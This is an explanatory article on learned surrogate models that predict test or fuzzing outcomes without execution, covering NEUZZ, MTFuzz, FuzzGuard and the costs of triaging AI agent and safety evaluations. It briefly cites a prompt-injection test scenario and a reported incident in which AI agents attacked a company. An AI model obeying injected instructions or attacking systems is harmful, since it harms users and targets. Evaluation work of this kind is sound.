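# Surrogate models that predict test outcomes without execution, and whether they can triage AI safety evaluations

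## What does it mean to predict a test's outcome instead of running it?

In software testing, a surrogate model is a learned model that predicts a test's outcome without running the test. It takes a description of the test as input and outputs a prediction, usually a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the test is to fail. The system under test is the program, simulated agent or AI model whose behaviour the tester wants to know about. An execution means running a test on that system and observing what happens. Executions take more time or money than predictions, and there are nearly always more possible tests than anyone can run.

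Much of the research comes from fuzzing, the practice of testing software with large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer typically takes a valid input, changes some of its bytes at random, runs the program on the result and checks for a crash. Many fuzzers also measure code coverage, which is the set of lines or branches that a run executes. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further, because a bug can only show up in code that runs.

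Suppose a program that opens image files has an undiscovered bug that makes it crash when a file declares a width of zero. A fuzzer produces a million damaged images to test it, but the program rejects most of them at its first check because the damage hit the signature at the start of the file. A surrogate trained on the first ten thousand executions would soon learn that the program rejects files with a broken signature, and the fuzzer could save many runs by skipping them. But if none of those ten thousand images had a width of zero, the surrogate has seen no example of the crash, and it may well score a file that would trigger it as low as the thousands that the program would reject.

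An AI evaluation has the same parts. Suppose a developer writes 2,000 scenarios to test whether an email assistant built on a language model will obey malicious instructions planted in the messages it reads. Executing one scenario means setting up a mock inbox, letting the assistant work through dozens of steps, and having a person or another model read the transcript to judge whether private messages leaked. A surrogate would read only the scenario and predict the verdict. A model that reads the transcript is a grader, not a surrogate, because the scenario has already been executed. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) applies testing vocabulary to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. It treats each benchmark task as a test case, the agent as the system under test, and an unsuccessful task as a failure.

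Unlike a program, which usually does the same thing with the same file every time, a language model may pass a scenario once and fail it on the next attempt. Each test of a language model therefore has a failure probability, the chance that a single run of it fails.

### Three jobs for a surrogate

A surrogate can propose new inputs, filter out inputs that are not worth running, or help estimate how often the system fails, and the same wrong prediction has different consequences in each of these uses.

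*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) uses a surrogate model to propose tests. One of the systems it tests is a simulated car that has learned to park. A small neural network takes the 24 numbers that describe a parking scene (the goal lane, the car's heading and starting position, and the slots already occupied) and predicts the probability of failure without starting the simulator. An evolutionary search then looks for scenes that score high and differ from those already chosen. It runs for up to 50 generations of 50 scenes, so the surrogate may score about 2,500 candidates for each scene that is proposed and run in the simulator. If a proposed scene doesn't cause a failure, the tester has wasted one simulation. If the surrogate gives a dangerous scene a low score, the search misses it, but there were too many possible scenes to cover anyway, and nobody has concluded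 that the untested ones are safe.

Filtering starts from existing tests that the tester would otherwise have run. Triage means using the surrogate's scores to decide which of these tests to run and which to skip. A miss is a test that the surrogate predicted would pass but that would have failed. When the tester skips such a test, they don't find a failure that ordinary testing would have found, and they can't see the mistake because skipped tests have no outcomes.

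In the third job, the tester wants to estimate the failure rate across all the tests. If every skipped test counts as a pass, each miss lowers the estimate. The standard remedy is importance sampling. The tester runs likely failures more often but gives every test a known, nonzero chance of being run, then reweights the results so that the estimate is unbiased. A miss then only makes the estimate noisier.

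Finding failures and estimating a success rate can require different ways of picking tasks. Asgari and colleagues tried fourteen ways of picking tasks without running the agent, on ten benchmarks. For estimating the success rate, a method that sorts tasks into categories and takes from each in turn did best on half of the benchmarks when it could pick a fifth of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs on real software, running GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 jobs picked this way reduced the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a result within 0.8 percentage points of the full one. For finding failures, it worked better to run the hardest tasks first, as rated by a separate language model. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the tasks picked by difficulty failed, compared with 27.4% of tasks picked at random, so using the 53.0% as the agent's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of almost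 two. Failures were also common here, at more than one task in four, which makes this a much easier setting than most safety testing.

### Measuring a surrogate

Suppose a tester has 10,000 tests, of which 100 would fail, and executes only the 500 that the surrogate flags.

| | Would fail | Would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and executed | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Skipped | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
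| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all tests that fail, is 1%. Recall is the share of all true failures that the surrogate flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged tests that really fail, here 80 of 500, or 16%. A random pick of 500 tests would contain only about five failures. Accuracy is close to useless at this base rate because a rule that predicts "pass" for every test is right 99% of the time without finding any failures, while the surrogate is right 95.6% of the time.

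Two further measures assess the whole ranking without a fixed cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a random failing test gets a higher score than a random passing one, so guessing scores 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves, and a random ranking scores the base rate. If the surrogate in the table gave only two scores, high and low, and ties counted half, its AUROC would be (0.80 + 0.958)/2, or about 0.88, where 0.958 is the share of passing tests it left unflagged. Its AUPRC would be 0.80 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.13. If only 10 tests in 10,000 failed and the surrogate still flagged the same shares of failing and passing tests, its AUROC would stay at 0.88, but its precision would drop to about 2%, because it would flag roughly 420 passing tests along with eight failing ones. Without the base rate, a tester can therefore learn very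 little from an AUROC about how many tests they would have to run to reach a given recall.

A more awkward problem is that, in practice, the tester sees only the table's top row. The tester can calculate precision from the tests that were run, but recall also depends on the 20 failures among the skipped tests. The tester can learn about those failures only by running some of the skipped tests.

How much can a clean sample prove? If each of n randomly chosen executions fails with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

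(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n random executions produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Tests that a surrogate picked do not count towards n because they are not a random sample.

Suppose the tester draws 300 tests from the skipped pile and all of them pass. With 20 failures among the pile's 9,500 tests, this will happen slightly more than half the time. The rule then bounds the pile's failure rate at 1%, which allows up to 95 failures. Since triage found 80 failures, the tester can only claim a recall of at least 80/(80 + 95), about 46%, even though the true recall is 80%.

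The same formula applies to repeated runs of one test when outcomes are random. Eight clean runs of a single scenario still leave room for a failure probability of 31%. (The shortcut gives 37.5%, since it is crude for small n.)

### What an execution costs

A fuzzer's target often finishes in well under a second, and a single run costs almost nothing. Agent evaluations cost much more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running three leading models on five software-agent benchmarks. As of June 2026, one pass over one benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270, which works out at about 75 cents to $12.50 per task. Web tasks fall in a similar range. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) puts a 300-task run at $166 to roughly $800, depending on the model and the software around it. In security testing, *SecProbe* (2026) budgets about $5,000, including a margin, to run 353 vulnerability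 tasks once each with nine models in two set-ups. That is around 80 cents an attempt, close to the 64 cents it cost to have a model build each task.

Those prices are for single runs, and a single run of a random system is weak evidence. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes an agent leaderboard whose operators spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats are needed because performance can drop sharply when consistency is required. On one customer-service benchmark, it can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed in all eight runs.

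The cost of executing a test includes grading, since a run has no outcome until it is graded. Grading can cost very little, as in the coding-agent runs of *WebArena-Pro*, where a model judged all 300 tasks for under $4. It can also cost more than the run. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers, and the attempts cost about $8,000. According to Hugging Face, grading adds $1,320 with a small model as judge and would cost about $16,600 with a larger one.

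Human judgment costs even more. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide for scoring medical AI cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and two cents when a language model did. Evaluations of weapons risk rely heavily on people. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to an Amazon model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They had 527 participants and 67 expert graders. Each of the roughly 700 plans received four to six expert reviews, for a total of at least 2,800. They don't give a price for the reviews, but they call the reliance on experts a significant cost. Participants can be as expensive as graders. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026)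 paid novices by the hour, and they attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions.

The largest single figure comes from an incident investigation, so it doesn't show what a routine evaluation costs. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Testers can also run out of time or model access before they run out of money. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model before release instead of the weeks they used to get, through a rate-limited connection they share with other testers.

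### When triage pays

Let N be the number of tests, c the cost of one execution, q the cost of one prediction, T the cost of training the surrogate (including any executions run to produce its training data) and s the share of tests skipped. Running everything costs Nc. Triage costs Nq + T + (1 − s)Nc. The second is smaller when

q + T/N < s · c.

Triage saves resources when training the surrogate and running it on every test takes fewer resources than executing the skipped tests would.

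Breaking even can be difficult for a fuzzer. If the program takes one millisecond per input, a prediction takes 0.2 milliseconds, and an hour of training serves 100 million inputs, the surrogate must let the fuzzer skip about 24% of inputs to break even. A surrogate that takes two milliseconds per prediction can't save time even if the fuzzer skips every input. Breaking even is much easier with agent tasks. The decision-tree models that Shi and colleagues use score a run in well under a millisecond, which is a negligible expense compared with a $2 task, so training accounts for most of the surrogate's cost. With 1,000 tasks at $2 each, predictions at one cent each and $600 spent on training runs, the surrogate must let evaluators skip about 31% of tasks to break even. That share falls close to zero if old logs can supply the training data.

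The inequality is easy to satisfy when executions are expensive, and even a useless surrogate can satisfy it, because the inequality has no term for missed failures. At $2 a test, running the 500 flagged tests in the table above costs $1,000 and finds 80 failures, or $12.50 per failure. Running the skipped tests would cost $19,000 and find 20 more, at $950 each. Many teams would decline to pay that for ordinary bugs in a coding agent, but it would be well worth paying if one of the 20 is a scenario in which a model helps someone build a weapon.

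But that calculation used the number 20, which the tester does not know. It is easy to save executions but hard to know what the skipped tests would have shown. This is hardest in safety evaluations, where the failures that matter are rare and a surrogate has seen few or no examples of them.

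## How does a fuzzer use a neural network as a stand-in for the program, and does it help?

*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented the first fuzzer that trains a neural network to imitate the program under test and then uses the network to choose which bytes to change. The fuzzer, also called NEUZZ, runs every input this surrogate proposes and does not use it to decide which ones to skip.

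Like most fuzzers, NEUZZ aims at code coverage, so its network predicts which edges an input will cover rather than whether the input will cause a crash. An edge is a jump from one block of code to the next, so an "if" statement has two edges leaving it. A function that returns 1 when an input triggers a bug and 0 otherwise would be flat almost everywhere, with a few sharp spikes, and a flat surface gives a search no direction. Inputs that reach a new edge are also rare, but they are much more common than inputs that trigger a bug. Predicting edges avoids having to predict rare failures, but even a perfect version of the network wouldn't show which inputs fail.

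### Why smooth a program?

Suppose a program takes a certain branch when a byte x is greater than 100. Plotted against x, the outcome is 0 up to 100 and 1 from 101 onwards. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where there is no slope at all. If the current input has x = 80, nothing about the program's behaviour nearby shows whether to raise x or lower it. Now replace the step with an S-shaped curve:

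f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 100)/10))

At x = 80 this curve has a value of 0.12 and a slope of about 0.01, so raising x raises the predicted chance of taking the branch. A neural network is also a smooth function, but it takes thousands of input bytes instead of a single x and makes predictions for thousands of edges instead of one. For each edge, its gradient is the list of slopes, one for each byte.

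The list is useful mainly because it ranks the bytes. In a file of 10,000 bytes, perhaps four control a given branch, so a fuzzer that picks bytes at random will mostly change the others. Earlier methods of smoothing a program analysed its code symbolically, which is too slow for large programs. Training a network requires only examples of inputs and the edges they covered.

Dongdong She and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that computes 3^(a+b) from two inputs and has a bug that appears only when the result is between 1 and 2. Random mutation easily finds inputs that give results on either side of that range but rarely finds one that gives a result inside it. When a network is trained on inputs from both sides, its output changes smoothly between them, and following that slope leads to values of a and b that trigger the bug.

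### The loop, step by step

1. **Collect inputs.** AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a widely used fuzzer that mutates inputs without any machine learning, runs for an hour on one processor core. On the ten programs that She and colleagues tested, this produced about 2,000 training inputs per program. NEUZZ uses files of up to 10 KB and pads the shorter ones with null bytes.

2. **Record the edges.** Each input gets a bitmap with a 1 for every edge it covered and a 0 for every other edge. AFL's map has 65,536 slots. NEUZZ drops the edges that no input has covered and merges edges that always occur together, which leaves about 4,000.

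3. **Train the network.** The network has one hidden layer. It takes the bytes of an input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ)], where n is the number of edges, yᵢ is the true bit for edge i and fᵢ is the network's output for it. This takes less than two minutes on a graphics card. Accuracy on held-out inputs averages about 95%.

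4. **Take gradients.** NEUZZ picks an edge and an existing input, or seed, and computes how strongly the output for that edge depends on each byte of the seed. It then sorts the bytes by the size of their gradient.

5. **Mutate.** The fuzzer changes the few bytes with the largest gradients, stepping them up and down through their possible values. The sign of the gradient gives the direction. It then repeats this with larger and larger groups of bytes. Ten rounds turn one seed into 5,120 new inputs, and 100 edges with two seeds each give about a million.

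6. **Execute and retrain.** NEUZZ runs all million inputs on the real program and keeps those that reach new edges. It retrains the network on them together with the older inputs that had reached new edges in their time, so that the network doesn't forget what it learned earlier.

One of the bugs NEUZZ found closely resembles the zero-width image example in the previous section. The program readelf prints the structure of Linux executables, and one field in the file's header gives the number of sections. NEUZZ set that field to zero, and readelf crashed. The network could help find this crash without predicting it. Its gradient identified the byte as one that affects which code runs, and NEUZZ then ran readelf with the byte's possible values one after another.

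### The original results

Dongdong She and colleagues ran NEUZZ and five other fuzzers for 24 hours on ten programs, mostly tools that read files such as PDFs, fonts and executables. Every fuzzer started from the same inputs, which AFL had generated in an hour. NEUZZ found 60 bugs and AFL found 29. NEUZZ also covered 24,317 edges that the starting inputs had not reached, 2.7 times AFL's 9,123.

Some of that ratio comes from leaving out the edges that the starting inputs had already covered. On readelf, NEUZZ added 4,942 edges and AFL added 746, a ratio of 6.6. But the first hour had already covered 4,490 edges, so the totals are 9,432 and 5,236, an 80% lead for NEUZZ. With those earlier edges included, its lead on the other nine programs ranges from almost nothing to 38%. Both counts are legitimate, and counting only new edges makes sense because late edges are the hard ones to reach, but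 "three times as much coverage" makes the difference sound bigger than it is.

She and her colleagues also chose NEUZZ's settings by comparing coverage on four programs (readelf, libjpeg, libxml and mupdf) that are among the ten they then tested it on. This would tend to favour NEUZZ on those four.

NEUZZ found bugs in 31 of 50 programs with known vulnerabilities, while AFL found bugs in 21. The programs came from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. NEUZZ also used an extra tool that exposes the program's comparisons with fixed "magic" values, so the result can't be attributed to the network alone.

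With a million mutations each, a purely linear model found nearly as many new edges as the neural network on readelf (1,723 against 1,800) but far fewer on mupdf (93 against 260). Retraining the network on new inputs raised its totals to 2,020 and 329. NEUZZ also did much better than an older design in which a recurrent network rejects about half of AFL's mutations. She et al. remark that such a filter only makes AFL get stuck at the same point in half as many runs.

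### What MTFuzz changed

*MTFuzz* (She, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) keeps the loop but trains the network to predict more: which edges an input covers, which chain of function calls led to each of them, and how close the input came to edges it missed. The closeness score is 1 for a covered edge, 0.5 for an uncovered edge if the input took the edge just before it, and 0 otherwise, so an edge that no input has taken can still have a nonzero label. All three predictions share an inner layer, and MTFuzz mutates the bytes that most affect that layer.

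It also changes how training treats rare edges. With ordinary cross-entropy, a network can do well on an edge that few inputs cover by always predicting that the next input won't cover it either. MTFuzz multiplies the penalty for missing a covered edge by

β = (inputs that don't cover the edge) / (inputs that do).

If 20 of 2,000 inputs cover an edge, β is 1,980/20 = 99. If no input covers it, the formula divides by zero, and reweighting can't help because there are no covering inputs to give weight to.

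MTFuzz found 71 bugs, compared with 60 for NEUZZ on the same programs, and covered about twice as many new edges on average. The shared layer also transferred between programs that read the same file format, such as two XML parsers, so there was no need to collect new training data for the second program.

### An independent test, and PreFuzz

*Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested NEUZZ and MTFuzz on 28 programs. Nine of these came from the original ten, so three sets of experiments now cover the same nine. The table shows how many new edges NEUZZ found for each new edge that AFL found. The last column uses a second way of counting edges, which Wu and colleagues prefer because it matches the rule the fuzzers use to decide whether an input is new.

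| Program | She and colleagues, 2018 | She and colleagues, 2020 | Wu and colleagues, 2022 | Same 2022 runs, second count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libjpeg | 10.9 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| objdump | 9.0 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| readelf | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| strip | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| libxml | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| harfbuzz | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| size | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| nm | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
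| mupdf | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

On these programs, the direction of the original result holds up well, including when other people test it, but the size of the lead is less stable. On libjpeg, the ratio fell from 10.9 to 1.1 between two papers from largely the same group, and most of the large ratios drop to between 1.5 and 3 under the second count.

The other 19 programs were common benchmarks in fuzzing papers from 2020, and NEUZZ beat AFL on only ten of them. By the second count, NEUZZ covered 67% more new edges than AFL in total on the nine original programs, but 8% fewer on the 19 added ones. Without one program, libsass, the two fuzzers are about level on the added programs. Over all 28 programs, NEUZZ's lead averages 10.5%. Wu and colleagues found that NEUZZ does better on larger programs. In a small program, other inputs have often already covered both sides of a branch, so flipping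 it reaches nothing new.

They then reversed NEUZZ's guidance so that it focused on the bytes with the smallest gradients. If the gradients were noise, this would make no difference. Average coverage fell from 22,395 edges to 20,724, still slightly above AFL's 20,265. So the gradients carry information and account for most of NEUZZ's average lead over AFL, but that lead is small. The reversed version did better on five of the 28 programs.

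The type of network hardly matters. Replacing NEUZZ's simple network with a convolutional or recurrent one changed coverage by 1% to 3%. With its separate program-analysis module switched off, so that only the networks differed, MTFuzz covered fewer edges than NEUZZ. Wu and colleagues explain that the network only has to reflect how the bytes of a seed relate to edges that inputs have already covered, so that the fuzzer can change those bytes and send the program down the neighbouring edge. They say it never has to predict anything about an unfamiliar part of the program, so an architecture that generalises better has little advantage.

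PreFuzz makes two changes to NEUZZ. It stops targeting a branch once inputs have covered both sides, and it adds random mutation, using the gradients to influence which bytes it picks. AFL's random stage found 2.3 new edges a second, compared with 0.26 for NEUZZ and 3.7 for PreFuzz's guided version of that stage. In its developers' tests, PreFuzz covered 43.1% more edges than NEUZZ and found 149 distinct crashes to NEUZZ's 92. The gradients seem to be more useful for guiding random search than for replacing it.

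### The 2023 re-evaluation

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller ran a much larger comparison in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023). They tested each fuzzer on 23 programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours per program, for a total of 690 days of computing per fuzzer. Repeated runs matter because fuzzing results vary a lot by chance. In the MTFuzz experiments, for example, five runs of one ordinary fuzzer on readelf averaged 3,407 new edges with a standard deviation of 1,005.

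AFL outperformed NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. Nicolae and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of the idea, Neuzz++, to fix practical problems in the older code. It improved on NEUZZ, but standard fuzzers still outperformed it on almost every program.

For the text-matching library pcre2, the network in Neuzz++ predicted edge coverage with an accuracy of 0.96 but a recall of 0.03, so it missed 97% of the edges that inputs covered.

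Those two numbers fit together easily. Pair every input with every edge, and let π be the share of pairs in which the input covers the edge. If both figures pool all the pairs, missed edges alone make up 0.97π of the total. All errors together make up 0.04, so

0.97π ≤ 0.04, and π ≤ 0.041.

Always predicting "not covered" would then be right in at least 95.9% of cases, so the trained network's 96% is no real improvement. NEUZZ and MTFuzz both had test accuracies of about 95%, but without the recall we can't tell how much their networks had learned about the edges that inputs did cover.

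The gradients can be useful even when recall is low. A network could score every edge below one half, and so predict none of them, while its scores still depend more on the bytes that matter than on the rest. The experiment with reversed guidance suggests that something like this happens. But triage uses the predictions themselves, and a filter with a recall of 0.03 would discard nearly everything it was supposed to keep.

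### Limits of the idea itself

Nicolae and colleagues also describe three limits that come from the approach and not from anyone's code.

A smooth function has to be wrong near a jump. In the earlier example, the program skips the branch at x = 99 and takes it at x = 101, but the curve only rises from 0.48 to 0.52. Far from the branch, the curve is nearly right. The errors are therefore concentrated at the boundary between two behaviours, which a fuzzer most needs to know about. A steeper curve would be more accurate there but would lose the slope elsewhere. If the 10 in the formula becomes 1, the slope at x = 80 drops from about 0.01 to about two billionths, which is too flat to guide the search.

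NEUZZ also often fails to reach the edge it picks, even though it changes the bytes that seem to control that edge. One likely reason is that an input must also pass every earlier check in the program, and changing several bytes at once can break a check that the seed passed.

The third limit matters most for rare failures. The network can't guide the fuzzer toward an edge that no training input has covered. In NEUZZ, this is because the second step of the loop deletes such edges from the network's outputs. NEUZZ can still reach a new edge by chance when it changes the bytes that affect a neighbouring one, as it did with the readelf crash. MTFuzz's closeness score provides information about edges one step past those already covered. Beyond that, the surrogate has no information about unreached code, however accurate it is on the rest.

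### The reply from NEUZZ's authors

She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, call the main conclusion of the re-evaluation "entirely wrong". They list four faults in how Nicolae and colleagues ran NEUZZ:

- an initialisation bug in persistent mode, a faster way of fuzzing in which one process handles many inputs in a row;
- a program crash;
- an error in collecting the training data, which came from several starting seeds;
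- a failure to collect all of NEUZZ's results.

They add that the training data was noisy and needed cleaning. After fixing these problems, they ran NEUZZ and AFL five times each on four programs. NEUZZ outperformed AFL on all four, by about 2% to 34%.

A fuzzer that crashes, or whose results are only partly counted, will lose however good its network is. Because of these faults, the score of 20 out of 23 isn't a reliable measure of NEUZZ until someone repeats the full comparison with working code. The reply doesn't do that. It reports 20 corrected runs per fuzzer, compared with 690 in the re-evaluation, and gives no corrected result for at least 19 of the 23 programs. It also compares against plain AFL, not AFL's stronger successors.

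The bugs that She and colleagues list are in a copy of NEUZZ, so they cast less doubt on the pcre2 figures, which come from Neuzz++. Their complaint about noisy data could still apply to those figures, since a network trained on poor data will predict poorly. The error at branches and the inability to predict unseen edges are conceptual limits that follow from the design, so fixing the test set-up would not change them. How often NEUZZ reaches the edges it targets is an empirical matter, and better training data might improve it.

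The two sides' coverage results are closer than their language suggests. The corrected leads of 2% to 34% are roughly in line with the 10.5% average that Wu and colleagues found a year before the disputed experiments, and they resemble the 2018 results once the first hour's edges count towards the total. NEUZZ probably beats plain AFL by a modest margin on many programs and by a lot on a few, but does no better or does worse on others. Comparisons over 24 hours also slightly favour NEUZZ, because it uses a graphics card and AFL doesn't need one. A survey from April 2026, *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, still summarises NEUZZ by its "substantial improvements" over AFL, and gives the number of programs as twelve instead of ten.

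### Surrogates for slower targets

Some later fuzzers use learned models where predictions are more useful. *Snowcat* (Gong, Peng and Fonseca, 2023) tests how an operating system's kernel behaves when several tasks run at once. The result of a test can depend on the order in which the tasks' steps interleave, and there are far too many orders to try them all. A fuzzer normally has to run a test to find out what it covers, which takes a lot of computing time in this setting, so Snowcat uses a learned model to predict the coverage.

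*Snowplow* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tests kernels, but its model chooses mutations. A kernel test is a short program made of system calls, and the fuzzer can insert a call or change an argument in many ways, few of which reach new code. Snowplow's model is called "white-box" because it uses the kernel's code as well as the test, whereas NEUZZ's network uses only the input bytes and the edges they led to.

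*DeepGo* (2025) applies prediction to directed fuzzing, where the tester wants to reach a particular place in the code, such as a recent patch. Its neural networks learn how mutating an input changes its path through the program, then predict the effects of untried mutations. A reinforcement-learning model uses those predictions to plan a sequence of mutations towards the target. DeepGo reached its targets faster than the fuzzers it was compared with. It relies more heavily on its network's predictions than NEUZZ does, because it plans several steps ahead on paths that haven't been executed, and an error in an early step carries over into the later ones.

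## Can a learned filter discard inputs without discarding the bug?

NEUZZ uses its network to propose inputs and then runs all of them. In a filter, another program proposes the inputs and the surrogate decides which to skip. *FuzzGuard* (Zong, Lv and colleagues, 2020) is such a filter for directed fuzzing, where the target is code the tester suspects of containing a bug, perhaps because of a published bug report or because it does something that often leads to bugs, such as copying strings.

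Their filter, also called FuzzGuard, sits between the program under test and AFLGo, a directed fuzzer derived from AFL. AFLGo already favours inputs that come close to the suspect code, yet in these experiments an average of 91.7% of its inputs never reached that code. Running these inputs wastes time, especially when the program is slow. A million runs of Podofo, a PDF library, take 76 hours.

FuzzGuard predicts whether an input will reach the suspect code. Inputs reach that code far more often than they trigger the bug. In one run on the image program GraphicsMagick, about 3,500 of 16 million inputs reached the code, and only the last of them triggered the bug. Since an input has to reach the code to trigger the bug, a filter that perfectly predicted which inputs reach the code would never discard one that triggers the bug.

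### How FuzzGuard decides what to skip

The surrogate is a small convolutional network, a type widely used to recognise objects in images. It reads an input's bytes and predicts how far the program will get towards the suspect code. To train it, FuzzGuard needs roughly equal numbers of inputs that reach that code and inputs that don't, but at the start of a run hardly any do. In another GraphicsMagick run, the first input to reach the suspect code came after more than 22.6 million executions.

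Zong and colleagues solve this by training first on earlier checkpoints, which are blocks of code that every path to the suspect code must pass through. They find these using a map of which blocks can follow which. In the earlier example of an image with a width of zero, the code just after the signature check would be a checkpoint, and many inputs would reach it long before one had a width of zero. FuzzGuard starts training once it has 50,000 inputs balanced between those that reach some checkpoint and those that don't, and it moves on to a later checkpoint when enough inputs reach that one. A single network covers all the checkpoints. If it predicts that an input will stop before the current checkpoint, FuzzGuard skips the input.

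AFLGo keeps moving on to new seeds, whose mutations can look quite different from earlier inputs, so a network trained on one seed's mutations may be wrong about another's. FuzzGuard therefore runs a random sample of each batch, normally 5%, and adds the results to its training data. The sample drops to about 3% when the batch's seed matches an earlier seed in more than 85% of its bits and AFLGo mutated both in the same way.

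FuzzGuard keeps the inputs that its network rejects in a pool. After each update, the new version of the network scores the pool again, and FuzzGuard runs any input that is now predicted to reach the suspect code. A wrongly rejected input can therefore still be run later, unless the fuzzing run ends first or FuzzGuard deletes the input. When memory is short, FuzzGuard deletes inputs that successive versions have rejected dozens of times. Those rejections are not independent evidence, because every version can make the same mistake about a path to the suspect code that no training input has taken.

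FuzzGuard updates the network when enough inputs reach a new checkpoint, or when too many of the inputs it accepts fail to reach the current one. It can count these false alarms because it runs every input it accepts. Wrongly rejected inputs don't trigger an update, and FuzzGuard detects only those that fall in the random sample.

### The replay experiment

Mutation is random, so two fuzzing runs on the same program produce different inputs and are hard to compare. Zong and colleagues first ran plain AFLGo once on each of 45 vulnerabilities in ten programs, until it triggered the bug or 200 hours had passed, and recorded every input in order. They then ran the same sequence through AFLGo with FuzzGuard attached. They calculated the time with the filter by subtracting the time AFLGo had spent on the inputs FuzzGuard skipped from the original time, then adding FuzzGuard's training and prediction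 time.

AFLGo had already run every input, so the researchers knew the true outcome of each one the filter skipped and could measure misses directly.

On average, FuzzGuard skipped 65.1% of the inputs and made fuzzing 5.4 times as fast, with speedups ranging from 1.3 to 17.1. FuzzGuard itself took 1.4 hours per vulnerability. It wrongly skipped an average of 0.02% of the inputs that would have reached the suspect code. All of these misses came from four vulnerabilities, and the highest rate was 0.3%.

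Precision was sometimes very low. In the GraphicsMagick run where 3,500 inputs reached the code, FuzzGuard missed 0.3% of them, or about ten. Its false positive rate was 2.2%, so out of 16 million inputs it accepted about 350,000 that didn't reach the code. Only about 1% of the inputs it accepted did. The false positives did little harm, since AFLGo would have run those inputs anyway, and FuzzGuard still cut the run from 13 hours to four.

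The checkpoints contributed most to the result. Without them, the average speedup fell to 2.6, and for 14 vulnerabilities FuzzGuard never collected enough balanced data to start training. Without the random sample, the speedup was 4.4.

To see what the network had learned, Zong and colleagues took an image that triggers a GraphicsMagick bug and blanked out as many bytes as they could without changing the prediction. The remaining bytes held the number of colours and the number of bits per pixel, the two values the program checks just before the suspect code. An image passes that check if it has a nonzero number of colours or fewer than 16 bits per pixel. To trigger the bug, it also needs more than eight bits per pixel, but the network's training labels didn't reflect that condition.

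### How strong is the evidence that no bug was lost?

Zong and colleagues report that FuzzGuard discarded no bug-triggering input for any of the 45 vulnerabilities. But AFLGo ran out of time on 25 of them before producing a triggering input, so the filter had none to discard. The evidence for the claim comes from the other 20 runs, each of which ended with one triggering input.

| How AFLGo's run ended | Runs | Average share of inputs skipped | Average speedup | Triggering inputs that FuzzGuard could have lost |
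|---|---|---|---|---|
| It triggered the bug | 20 | 57% | 4.1 | 20 |
| It reached 200 hours | 25 | 72% | 6.4 | 0 |

The highest speedup, 17.1, comes from a run that timed out without triggering the bug. FuzzGuard processed the same inputs in 11.7 hours instead of 200, which is useful, but it didn't find a bug 17 times as fast. The speedup was less than two in 11 of the 20 runs that did trigger the bug.

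The filter discarded no triggering input in 20 cases, so the rule of three puts its chance of discarding one below 3/20, or 15% (14% by the exact formula). This bound assumes that the 20 cases are independent, but eight of them come from one program, Libming, which handles Flash files.

The result is still much better than chance. If FuzzGuard had skipped the same share of inputs at random in each run, it would have lost about 11 of the 20 triggering inputs, and its chance of keeping all 20 would have been about one in 12 billion.

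Zong and colleagues put the chance of losing a triggering input at 0.02%, the same as the average miss rate for reaching inputs. This assumes that triggering inputs are a random sample of the reaching ones, and there is no particular reason to think they are. They attribute misses to unrepresentative training data, and say that a missed input may reach the suspect code along a path absent from that data. An input that triggers a bug could easily take such a path. A miss rate per input also gives these paths very little weight, because most mutations of a seed are nearly identical. In the GraphicsMagick run, one unseen path could account for all ten misses and the rate would still be only 0.3%.

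The run with 22.6 million executions is more encouraging. The first input to reach the suspect code seems also to have triggered the bug, since the run ended there, and FuzzGuard kept it without ever having seen an input reach that code. It could do this because it was still predicting whether inputs would reach an earlier checkpoint, which is easier to predict. Filtering this way saved less work, however. FuzzGuard skipped only a third of the inputs in that run, for a speedup of 1.4 times.

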